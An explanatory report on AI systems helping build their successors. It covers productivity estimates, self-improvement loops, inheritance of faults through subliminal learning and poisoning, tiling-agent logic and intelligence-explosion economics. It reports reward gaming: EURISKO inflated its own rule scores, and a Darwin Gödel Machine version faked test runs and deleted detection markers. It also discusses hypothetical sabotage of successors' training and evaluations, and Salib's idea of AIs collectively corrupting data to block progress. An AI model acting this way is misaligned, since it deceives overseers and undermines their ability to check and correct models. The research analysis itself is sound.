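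People also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's colleagues at METR built a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. In a more valuable example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic didn't save four years of work, though, because nobody would have spent that long on the fixes.

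Finally, researchers may write more code because AI has made it fun. After considering all this, Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, AI progress would speed up by less than that, because research also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply.

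Evidence from outside the frontier companies also suggests that code counts exaggerate AI's effect on productivity. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that found AI use raised lines of code written more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on how often developers released software. Epoch AI has tried measuring effort instead of length. Three AI models read a proposed code change and estimate how many hours a person would have needed to write it, and Epoch uses the middle estimate. This should help with padded code, but a tool that nobody needed would still be credited with the hours it might have taken.

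### Why staff surveys are no better

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic considers a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, so their own estimates are poor evidence of the real effect. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of them were new to AI tools, so the error may be smaller at Anthropic.

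The question itself can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes four:

- how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it
- how many more employees of the same quality the company would need without AI
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what fraction of the work AI does

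The answers can differ widely. Suppose an engineer spends 39 hours of her week on ordinary work that AI does not speed up, and one hour having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. Without AI, that work would have taken 79 hours, so by the third measure she is almost twice as fast. But if the dashboard is only slightly useful, she could have achieved as much without AI by working only slightly faster. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

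Redwood Research estimates, with low confidence, that by the first measure AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as productive in the spring of 2026. It thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa's estimate, based on the growth in Anthropic's code, is 2.5. Both estimates depend on judgement, and a company could do better with its own records, for example by sampling completed projects and finding out how many contributed anything to the next model.

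### Bounded loops and recursive gains

An AI system can improve AI without the gains compounding. In a bounded improvement loop, a system repeatedly improves one thing, but its ability to find improvements stays the same. For example, an agent might speed up a piece of training code by 30%, then 10%, then 2%, because it has used up the easy changes and is no better at finding the hard ones. A recursive gain occurs when the improved system is also better at finding further improvements.

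To show that a gain is recursive, researchers need to establish that the new system makes more progress than the old one on the same unfamiliar problem with the same budget, and that the old system's work caused the difference. In Anthropic's speed-up test, later Claude models were much better than earlier ones at improving the same code, which meets the first condition but not the second. The later models also had more computing power, new data and a great deal of human work behind them, and the test can't show how much of the improvement came from their predecessors' work.

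#### EURISKO

Around 1980, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build a program that could recursively improve itself. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics using rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases, but stopped finding interesting results. Lenat thought it needed new rules for the new concepts it had found, so he designed its successor, EURISKO, with rules that could modify other rules, including the ones that did the modifying.

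EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players designed fleets of spaceships. The program won the national tournament in 1981 with a large number of small, heavily armed ships, and won again the next year under different rules. But Lenat guided the program throughout and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

The program also shows how a recursive process can go wrong. EURISKO assigned each rule a value based partly on the discoveries it had contributed to. One rule rose to nearly the highest possible value by adding its own name to the list of contributors to valuable discoveries, although it had not become better at discovering anything. EURISKO was recursive in design because it could change its own rules, but it never produced the sustained improvement that Lenat wanted.

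#### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to improve programs. A person supplies a program and a way to score it. The models suggest changes, ordinary software runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method in use since 1969.

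AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which shortened training by about 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had helped to build its own successor. But a model that takes 1% less time to train is no better at suggesting changes to code. Even if AlphaEvolve found ten such savings, training time would fall by less than 10%. AlphaEvolve's designers described the benefit to later versions as moderate, with a delay of months.

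METR (2026) adds that results like AlphaEvolve's are hard to compare with what people would have achieved with similar effort, and that successes are more likely to be reported than failures. AlphaEvolve is a very good bounded loop. Its gains could become recursive if Google used the saved computing time to train a model that was better at research, but engineers would have to decide to do that.

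#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, described in 2025 by researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and elsewhere, comes closer to recursive self-improvement. It starts as a simple coding agent that can edit files and run commands. The agent examines its own failures and rewrites part of its own code, and the system tests the new version on real bug reports from open-source software. Working versions go into an archive, and any of them can produce the next one. After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of the bugs, up from 20% at the start. Its changes to itself included better editing tools and a step that tries several solutions before choosing one.

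Rewriting an agent is a coding job, so a better coding agent might also be better at rewriting itself. To test this, researchers had the original agent do all the rewriting. Scores rose at first but levelled off sooner than when the improved agents did the work. This is evidence of a real but limited recursive gain, since the language model inside the agent never changed and better tools can improve the same model's performance only up to a point.

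Like EURISKO, the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a score. Some versions claimed to have run tests that they had not run. The researchers added markers to the agent's records so that software could detect these false claims, and set the system to reduce them. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

#### OpenAI's self-improvement measures

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level. The company's 2025 safety framework defined "High" as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could meet that definition without any recursive gain. The next level, "Critical", covered fully automated AI research, or making a new generation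 of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

OpenAI also tracks its progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists the index among the outputs of research. The index measures how capable a model is, regardless of what made it so. If scores began to rise faster, the cause could be better researchers, human or AI, or more chips. METR notes that attributing any of the rise to AI would also require estimating what everything else contributed.

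## Whether a system's goals pass to the one it builds

AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training slightly faster, which is unlikely to have affected what later versions of Gemini try to do. An AI system that writes a new model's training examples or grades its answers has much more influence over what that model tries to do. If the system has a fault, the new model may learn it and pass it on to models it helps train.

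### What counts as a successor

A successor is an AI system that an earlier system helped to design, train or evaluate, and that takes over the earlier system's work. This definition covers several quite different relationships between the two systems. The earlier system could be, for instance, a coding model that has learned to tamper with tests when it can't pass them.

Suppose the model helps engineers fine-tune a copy of itself, that is, train it a little further on new material, such as medical questions. The copy starts with the same weights, so it will probably still tamper with tests unless the new training discourages that. The copy would inherit the habit even if the engineers had done the work without the model's help, though it would then not be a successor by this definition.

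The model might instead write new software around itself, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it improved its own editing tools. The new agent is a successor because the old one designed it, but it runs on the same model, with the same habit. New software can also add faults. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, call it "misevolution" when an agent stores an unsafe shortcut in its memory, or creates and uses a malicious tool. They found that reminding agents about safety gave only superficial protection.

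A third kind of successor is a student model trained on the older model's outputs, such as its solutions to programming problems. The student may start from the same weights as the older model or from quite different ones. It could learn to tamper from any solutions that involve tampering, so engineers would want to remove those before training.

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it inherits nothing directly from an older model. The older model can still affect it by filtering its training data, grading its answers or testing it. Frontier models often combine this indirect influence with training on an older model's outputs. For example, a company might pre-train a model from scratch on data that an older model filtered, then post-train it on the older model's solutions.

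The definition doesn't specify how much a model must help build a new one for the new one to count as its successor. Fixing one bug in the training code is help, but it probably shouldn't be enough. For safety, it is more useful to ask what the older model could have changed.

### Accidents and sabotage

An older model can pass on a fault, by accident or on purpose, through the training data, the reward signal or the evaluations.

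| Route | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of its sample solutions tamper with tests | It plants examples that teach the new model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase |
| Reward signal | As a judge, it fails to recognise tampering and gives full marks | It gives higher marks to answers that favour its own goal |
| Evaluations | It writes tests that miss the faults it has itself | It hides a result that would have stopped the release |

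Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned with sabotage. They add that a misaligned agent could slow or subvert research meant to reduce misalignment, leaving its successors with the same problem. To do any of this deliberately, an agent needs a goal that outlasts its current task and some understanding of how its work affects the next model. Accidents require neither, so they are the more immediate worry. They should also be easier to find, because a model that writes bad examples by accident isn't trying to conceal them.

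Liu and colleagues report that contaminating only 1% to 5% of the training data with bad examples was enough to make models dishonest in areas unrelated to those examples. Reducing the share of bad examples made the models only slightly more honest.

Evaluations might not reveal the damage. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". If evaluators missed misaligned models they knew existed, they would be unlikely to detect an inherited fault that nobody suspected.

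### Subliminal learning

Filtering out bad examples works only if the fault is visible in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through data that appears to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
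2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining replies. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, and may also mention owls when answering everyday questions. Cloud and colleagues reported the same effect with a misaligned teacher. They found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba, they found it for only a few animals, including cats and pandas.

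Cloud and colleagues concluded that the preference passes only if the teacher and student share a base model, and they gave a mathematical argument for why sharing one would help. The argument assumes that training has moved the teacher's weights slightly away from the base model's. When a student that starts from the same base learns to imitate the teacher, even on lists of numbers, its weights tend to move in a similar direction, so the student tends to acquire the teacher's preference too. If the student had different starting weights, the same numbers would move them in a different direction.

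#### How robust is it?

Other researchers soon found that the effect depends on details of the training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended heavily on context. One Qwen student, trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when its instructions matched those it had seen in training. With no such instructions, it mentioned them in 13%, slightly more than the 9% for an untrained model.

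Feng and colleagues disagree about LoRA. When they chose the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each size of add-on, the smallest add-ons passed on the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained by full fine-tuning, which lets all the weights change. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. Other ways of keeping a student close to its starting point strengthened the effect too. All these methods are common in ordinary training, and an engineer might use any of them to try to prevent unwanted changes.

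A shared base model now looks helpful rather than essential for subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small Pythia models, whose developers released versions with different starting weights and training-data orders. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
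|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gains are increases in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. The last column overstates the typical effect because it leaves out students that failed to beat every control. Even so, the drop from 35.3 points to 0.8 is large. A company that trains its next model from scratch probably faces much less risk from hidden signals in number lists than one that fine-tunes the old model on that model's own output.

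Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared about as often, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, but students from another model family, OLMo, showed only 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns to reproduce that shift. This would explain why the effect is weaker between different models, because the direction that best accounts for one model's numbers is less useful for predicting another's.

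#### Traits that change on the way

A student model may not inherit exactly the same traits as its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours. Students' preferences for related things often increased too, sometimes by more than their preference for the thing the teacher favoured. Engineers who know that an old model flatters its users should therefore test the new one for other traits as well as flattery.

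Ordinary text can pass on more than numbers can. In experiments on "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a favourite country answers everyday questions, and software removes every answer that seems to refer to that country. Student models trained on the remaining answers can still pick up the preference, even if they come from a different model family. Feng and colleagues note that in this case careful readers can often find subtle traces of the preference in the data, so better filtering might help.

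A model can even influence a student without writing anything. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start with an existing dataset in which each question has a preferred answer and a rejected one. They score each pair by how much an instruction such as "You love owls" makes the teacher lean towards the preferred answer:

score = log(odds with the instruction) − log(odds without it)

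Here the odds are the teacher's probability of giving the preferred answer divided by its probability of giving the rejected one. If the instruction raises the odds from 2 to 4, the score is log 2. Researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them, and the student can pick up the preference. The same could happen when a company uses an old model to choose the best examples from a human-written dataset, because the selection reflects the model's preferences.

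### Compounding over generations

The effect of a small risk per generation depends on how many generations there are. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a lasting fault, meaning one that every later model inherits. The share of lines of successors that are still sound after n generations is

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which is 67% after 20 generations. If checks catch nine new faults in ten before the model takes over, the risk per generation falls to 0.2%, and 96% of lines are sound. If a generation lasted two and a half months, as between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 generations would take a little over four years.

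Both the 2% and the nine in ten are only illustrations, and the result can change a great deal under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Lines sound after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| 2% risk, no checks | 67% |
| 2% risk, checks catch nine new faults in ten | 96% |
| The same, but each check can also catch and repair inherited faults | 99.8% |
| No checks, risk halves every five generations | 83% |
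| No checks, risk doubles every five generations | 20% |

The most important assumption is that faults are independent, but one generation's problems could easily affect the next generation's chances of having a fault. A builder with a slightly distorted idea of good work may train a successor whose idea is a little more distorted, even though neither would count as faulty. The risk would then rise, as in the last row. It could also fall if each generation finds better ways to align the next. Anthropic considers both possible. Its models might discover solutions that people haven't, or today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors".

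The checks may not be independent either. The 99.8% figure assumes that each check has a 90% chance of catching a fault the previous ones missed, which is unlikely if the company runs the same test every time. If the checking model shares the builder's blind spots, the checks might catch none of the faults that matter, and the figure would then fall back to 67%. Having a model from another family do some of the checking would help.

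The public also can't count on different companies making different mistakes. If ten independent lines of AI systems each had a 67% chance of staying sound, all ten would fail about once in 60,000 times. But they could fail together if all ten companies used the same flawed method of grading answers.

Independence fails badly in Pistillo and colleagues' "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent influences the training of its successor and sabotages the evaluations that should have caught the problem. The successor is more capable, so it can do the same to the next model more effectively. In the simple model, this means that one missed fault disables the checks on all later generations. Pistillo and colleagues present the cycle as a risk, not something that has already happened, but they think it could begin well before AI research is fully automated. Experiments so far support separate parts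 of the cycle, showing that models can transmit traits and that evaluations can miss misalignment. Finding out whether faults grow, fade or turn into something else would require a study over several generations.

### Can a builder trust its successor?

An AI system that wanted to pass its goals to a more capable successor would face much the same problem as the engineers who made it. It could not check all of the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could predict them exactly, it would have little need to build the successor. It would therefore have to trust the successor for general reasons, such as knowing how the successor makes decisions.

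Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their draft, describes "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents. The name refers to the repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor.

In the simplest version, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. Its successor would follow the same rule, so it would take only actions it had proved safe. To approve the successor, the builder must infer that an action is safe from the fact that the successor has proved it safe. Since both use the same logic, this inference requires the builder to trust its own logic.

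A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Suppose a system of logic can prove, for some claim C, the statement "if C has a proof in this system, then C is true". Take a sentence L that means "if L has a proof in this system, then C is true". Logicians have standard ways to write such self-referential sentences.

- If L had a proof, the system could use it to prove C, and it accepts that C would then be true.
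- So if L has a proof, C is true. But that is exactly what L means, so the system has just proved L.
- L therefore has a proof, and C follows.

A system that accepted all its own proofs in advance could prove any statement, including 2 + 2 = 5, which would make its proofs worthless. The builder can accept a particular proof once it has seen it, but it can't commit in advance to accepting all of them.

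The builder could avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker logic, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would have to give its own successor a weaker logic still, and eventually the logic would be too weak to be useful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to continue the chain forever without the logic falling below a chosen strength. Neither looks like a sensible way for a real agent to think. One of them works only because the agents believe, wrongly as far as anyone knows, that standard set theory contradicts itself.

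*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a more practical compromise, in which the second agent may think but not act. A successor could propose a new design, for example, and the original system would check it before anyone used it. For a machine that rewrites itself, the equivalent is to put some parts of its code off limits. The compromise gives up some of the benefit, because the original system has to understand each proposal well enough to check it.

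Trusting a successor without good reason doesn't work either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task because it trusts its future self to do it. The future self reasons the same way, and the task never gets done.

Löb's theorem applies to agents that require proof. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents reasoning with probabilities avoid it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance, and they sketch proofs that certain idealised agents would have no reason to modify themselves.

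The proofs need strong assumptions. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then presses one again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects red on the other press, it will press red too and get $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. One of the proofs assumes that the agent never settles for the worse outcome in this way, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

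Today's language models don't prove that an action is safe before taking it, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from building successors. The tiling work is more useful for setting the standard that a builder should have some reason to trust its successor that doesn't depend on foreseeing every action. Neither AI systems nor people have a very good reason of this kind yet.

### Would an AI want to build a successor?

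*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Peter Salib, 2024) argues in three steps that an AI system might prefer not to build a successor if it cannot be sure of the successor's goals. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the usual reasons for thinking advanced AI would be dangerous to people are also reasons for thinking a successor would be dangerous to the AI that built it. When he writes of an AI's fears and wants, he means only that it would act as if it had them.

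#### A more capable successor would be a threat

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and is considering whether to build a better AI. If the new AI has a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will compete for resources, and the new one will probably win. Giving it the same goal may not help. If the goal is "make as many paper clips as I can", each AI counts only its own paper clips, so they are still rivals.

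An AI that builds a successor might have both share a single reward, but the successor could still learn a different goal from it. For example, if training rewarded the builder for making paper clips and it made them by bending wire, it may have come to value bending for its own sake. The successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. It would make more paper clips, but the builder would consider it a failure.

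Something like this has happened on a small scale. Researchers trained an agent to open locked chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

Some critics asked whether the problem arises if an AI changes itself instead of building a separate system. Salib answered on the AI Alignment Forum that it does, because the changed system might have different goals and would then want to keep them.

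An AI may be able to align its successor. Running the same program on faster chips should leave its goals largely intact, and an AI might find improvements to its code that it could prove harmless. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but points out that people might notice the many physical steps an AI would need to take to get it, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities.

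Salib argues that an AI could bind a successor to its real goals only if it could first find and interpret them among billions of weights. Subliminal learning, which researchers discovered after he wrote, suggests another way. A teacher model can pass a preference to a student from the same base model without interpreting anything, so an AI that fine-tuned a copy of itself on its own output might keep many of its goals without extra effort. The method would be risky because students also pick up related traits, and learning to imitate an old model doesn't by itself make a new one more capable.

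#### It would notice the threat before it could remove it

In his second step, Salib expects an AI to gain three abilities in order of difficulty, first recognising the risk from a successor, then improving itself, and finally aligning the result. An AI that can do advanced AI research should be able to understand that a new system might have different goals. Most people can understand that risk, while only a few can advance the field and nobody has solved alignment.

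If Salib is right, AI progress should level off at about human ability, provided that AI systems have a say in it, and people would have a chance to solve alignment first. He also considers the possibility that alignment is easier than improving AI. An AI could then safely improve itself at once, but people should be able to solve alignment too, since they can already improve AI.

This step assumes that a system that understands the risk will act on it. A language model can write a good essay on why successors are dangerous and then, when an engineer asks, repair the code that trains one. It may have no goals that outlast the task, and so none that a successor would threaten. There could also be a selection effect. If only some systems object to being replaced, the others will be the first to build successors.

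*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues, contrary to Salib, that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. This is not reassuring, because an AI would correct what it regards as flaws, which may not be the flaws that worry people.

#### AI systems could refuse together

One cautious AI would achieve little if others went ahead with self-improvement. Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code, and exact copies could predict one another's choices. Cooperation might also be easier because only a few systems may be capable of self-improvement at first. He suggests that AI systems could stop people from building more capable AI by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results.

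The company would regard that as sabotage, whatever the motive. It would also be hard to sustain. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Copies of one model might coordinate, but they would also have to deal with rival companies' models and every new model that people trained.

The reply that best fits current practice is that people tell AIs to build successors, so an AI doesn't have to want one. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code because engineers ask it to. If a model refused to work on machine learning, its developers would probably treat the refusal as a defect and train it away. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that people might improve AI by using narrow systems that aren't aware of their own goals. He calls this a serious danger but says it falls outside his argument, which is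 about systems that act rationally to achieve their goals.

His argument may therefore hold for an AI that is free to choose and still give little reason to expect AI research to slow down while people give the instructions. It gives even less reason to rule out accidental inheritance, because a model with no goals for its successor can still write training examples that teach the successor to tamper with its tests.

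## Whether self-built successors would make progress accelerate

Companies already have AI systems working on their successors, and each successor should be better at the work than the last. That alone doesn't make progress accelerate, because each improvement may also be harder to find than the one before. Economists have tried to measure which effect is stronger. Some of their estimates imply that progress would accelerate, and others imply that it wouldn't.

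### Good's argument and its modern form

I. J. Good published a two-sentence version of the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) that this leaves a step unstated, which is that the better machine goes on to design a better one still.

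Good's "unquestionably" goes too far. Suppose each machine is twice as good at finding improvements as the one that designed it, but the remaining improvements are three times as hard to find. Progress would slow even though each machine was smarter than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection.

The modern argument starts with an AI system that only needs to do AI research about as well as an expert, and relies on the company being able to run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, whereas frontier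 companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop using the same chips to serve customers.

These AI researchers then improve their own software. If they make it twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips, and the larger workforce improves the software further. Human researchers call this a software-driven intelligence explosion if progress accelerates without more hardware. They focus on software because a company can deploy a better model almost immediately but needs years to build a chip factory.

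### The threshold

Let S be the efficiency of the software, so that S doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Let E be research effort. Most of the models use some version of this equation:

growth rate of S = c · E^λ · S^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software half as fast once it is twice as good.

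With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as S rises. Companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Once AI does all the research, though, effort grows in proportion to S. Replacing E with a multiple of S gives

growth rate of S = c′ · S^(λ − β)

where c′ is another constant. The growth rate rises with S only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

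If β is 1, the growth rate changes as follows.

| r | After software becomes 10 times as efficient | After 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |
| 1.0 | No change | No change |
| 0.8 | 0.63 times as fast | 0.40 times as fast |

The table starts from the moment of full automation. Progress might jump at that moment, when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones. With a value of 0.8, progress could still be dramatic for a while, but it would then slow down instead of continuing to accelerate.

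### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). It used the number of papers published in a field as a stand-in for research effort, and compared its growth with how fast the field's software became more efficient. Its central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

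These estimates are very uncertain. For language models, which had the highest central estimate, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fade.

Papers are also a poor measure of effort. Language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and owe a great deal to computer vision research. A count of language papers misses that work. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured effort by OpenAI's own staff and computing power since late 2022. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by cost, the two together grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency roughly tripled. These figures put r at about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, though they exclude outside research that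 OpenAI learned from.

Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about today's pace. The second would then take 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

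A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord's version of the equation doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, a rough calculation puts the tenfold pace at about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so it matters more whether r would stay above 1 after automation. Chan and colleagues say their result holds only if it does and nothing else gets in the way.

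### Computing power for experiments

The equation treats research as if it were all thinking. But someone with an idea for a better training method also has to test it, which takes chips, and in a software-driven explosion the number of chips is fixed.

Ho and Whitfill made a simple correction for this. OpenAI spends about two-thirds of its research money on computing, so they assumed that extra researchers without extra chips would bring only a third of the usual benefit. This cuts r from 1.2 to 0.4 and from 1.9 to 0.63, and puts all of their estimates below 1.

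The size of the correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between thinking and experiments. The simple correction assumes σ is 1. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, and an explosion needs only r above 1. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. Acceleration could then continue indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But in that case, human researchers could have started an explosion without AI.

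Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which suggests that computing can readily replace people.

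But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed far more computing in 2024 than in 2014. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments a company could afford at close to the scale of the largest models. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests they couldn't replace experiments with more research labor. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that no amount of thinking can make up for a missing experiment.

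Neither number deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, because a press report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly off.

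The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. To some extent they already can. Researchers routinely train a series of small models and extrapolate their performance to larger ones. Automated researchers might learn to do this better, though nobody knows how much better.

Progress may still accelerate a lot under a firm limit on computing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83, so computing eventually holds research back. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit a year's progress into about twelve days. The maximum speed-up shrinks quickly as σ falls. If thinking and computing have equal weight in the formula, a σ of 0.5 allows only a 2-fold speed-up.

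### Algorithms that need scale

Past progress may also be a misleading guide, because companies were buying more chips throughout. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without many of that period's improvements, and used estimates from the literature for others. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

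Much of the missing progress seems to come from improvements that matter more in larger models. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time, to transformers, which process many words in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

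Extrapolated to the computing power of 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain. Transformers contributed a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold. Together, those two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for improvements that multiply. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had about 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

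If this is right, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find fewer gains than past researchers did, and the historical estimates of r are too high. Chan and colleagues accept that the estimates could be too high for this reason, but they also list reasons the estimates could be too low, such as the omission of most progress in post-training.

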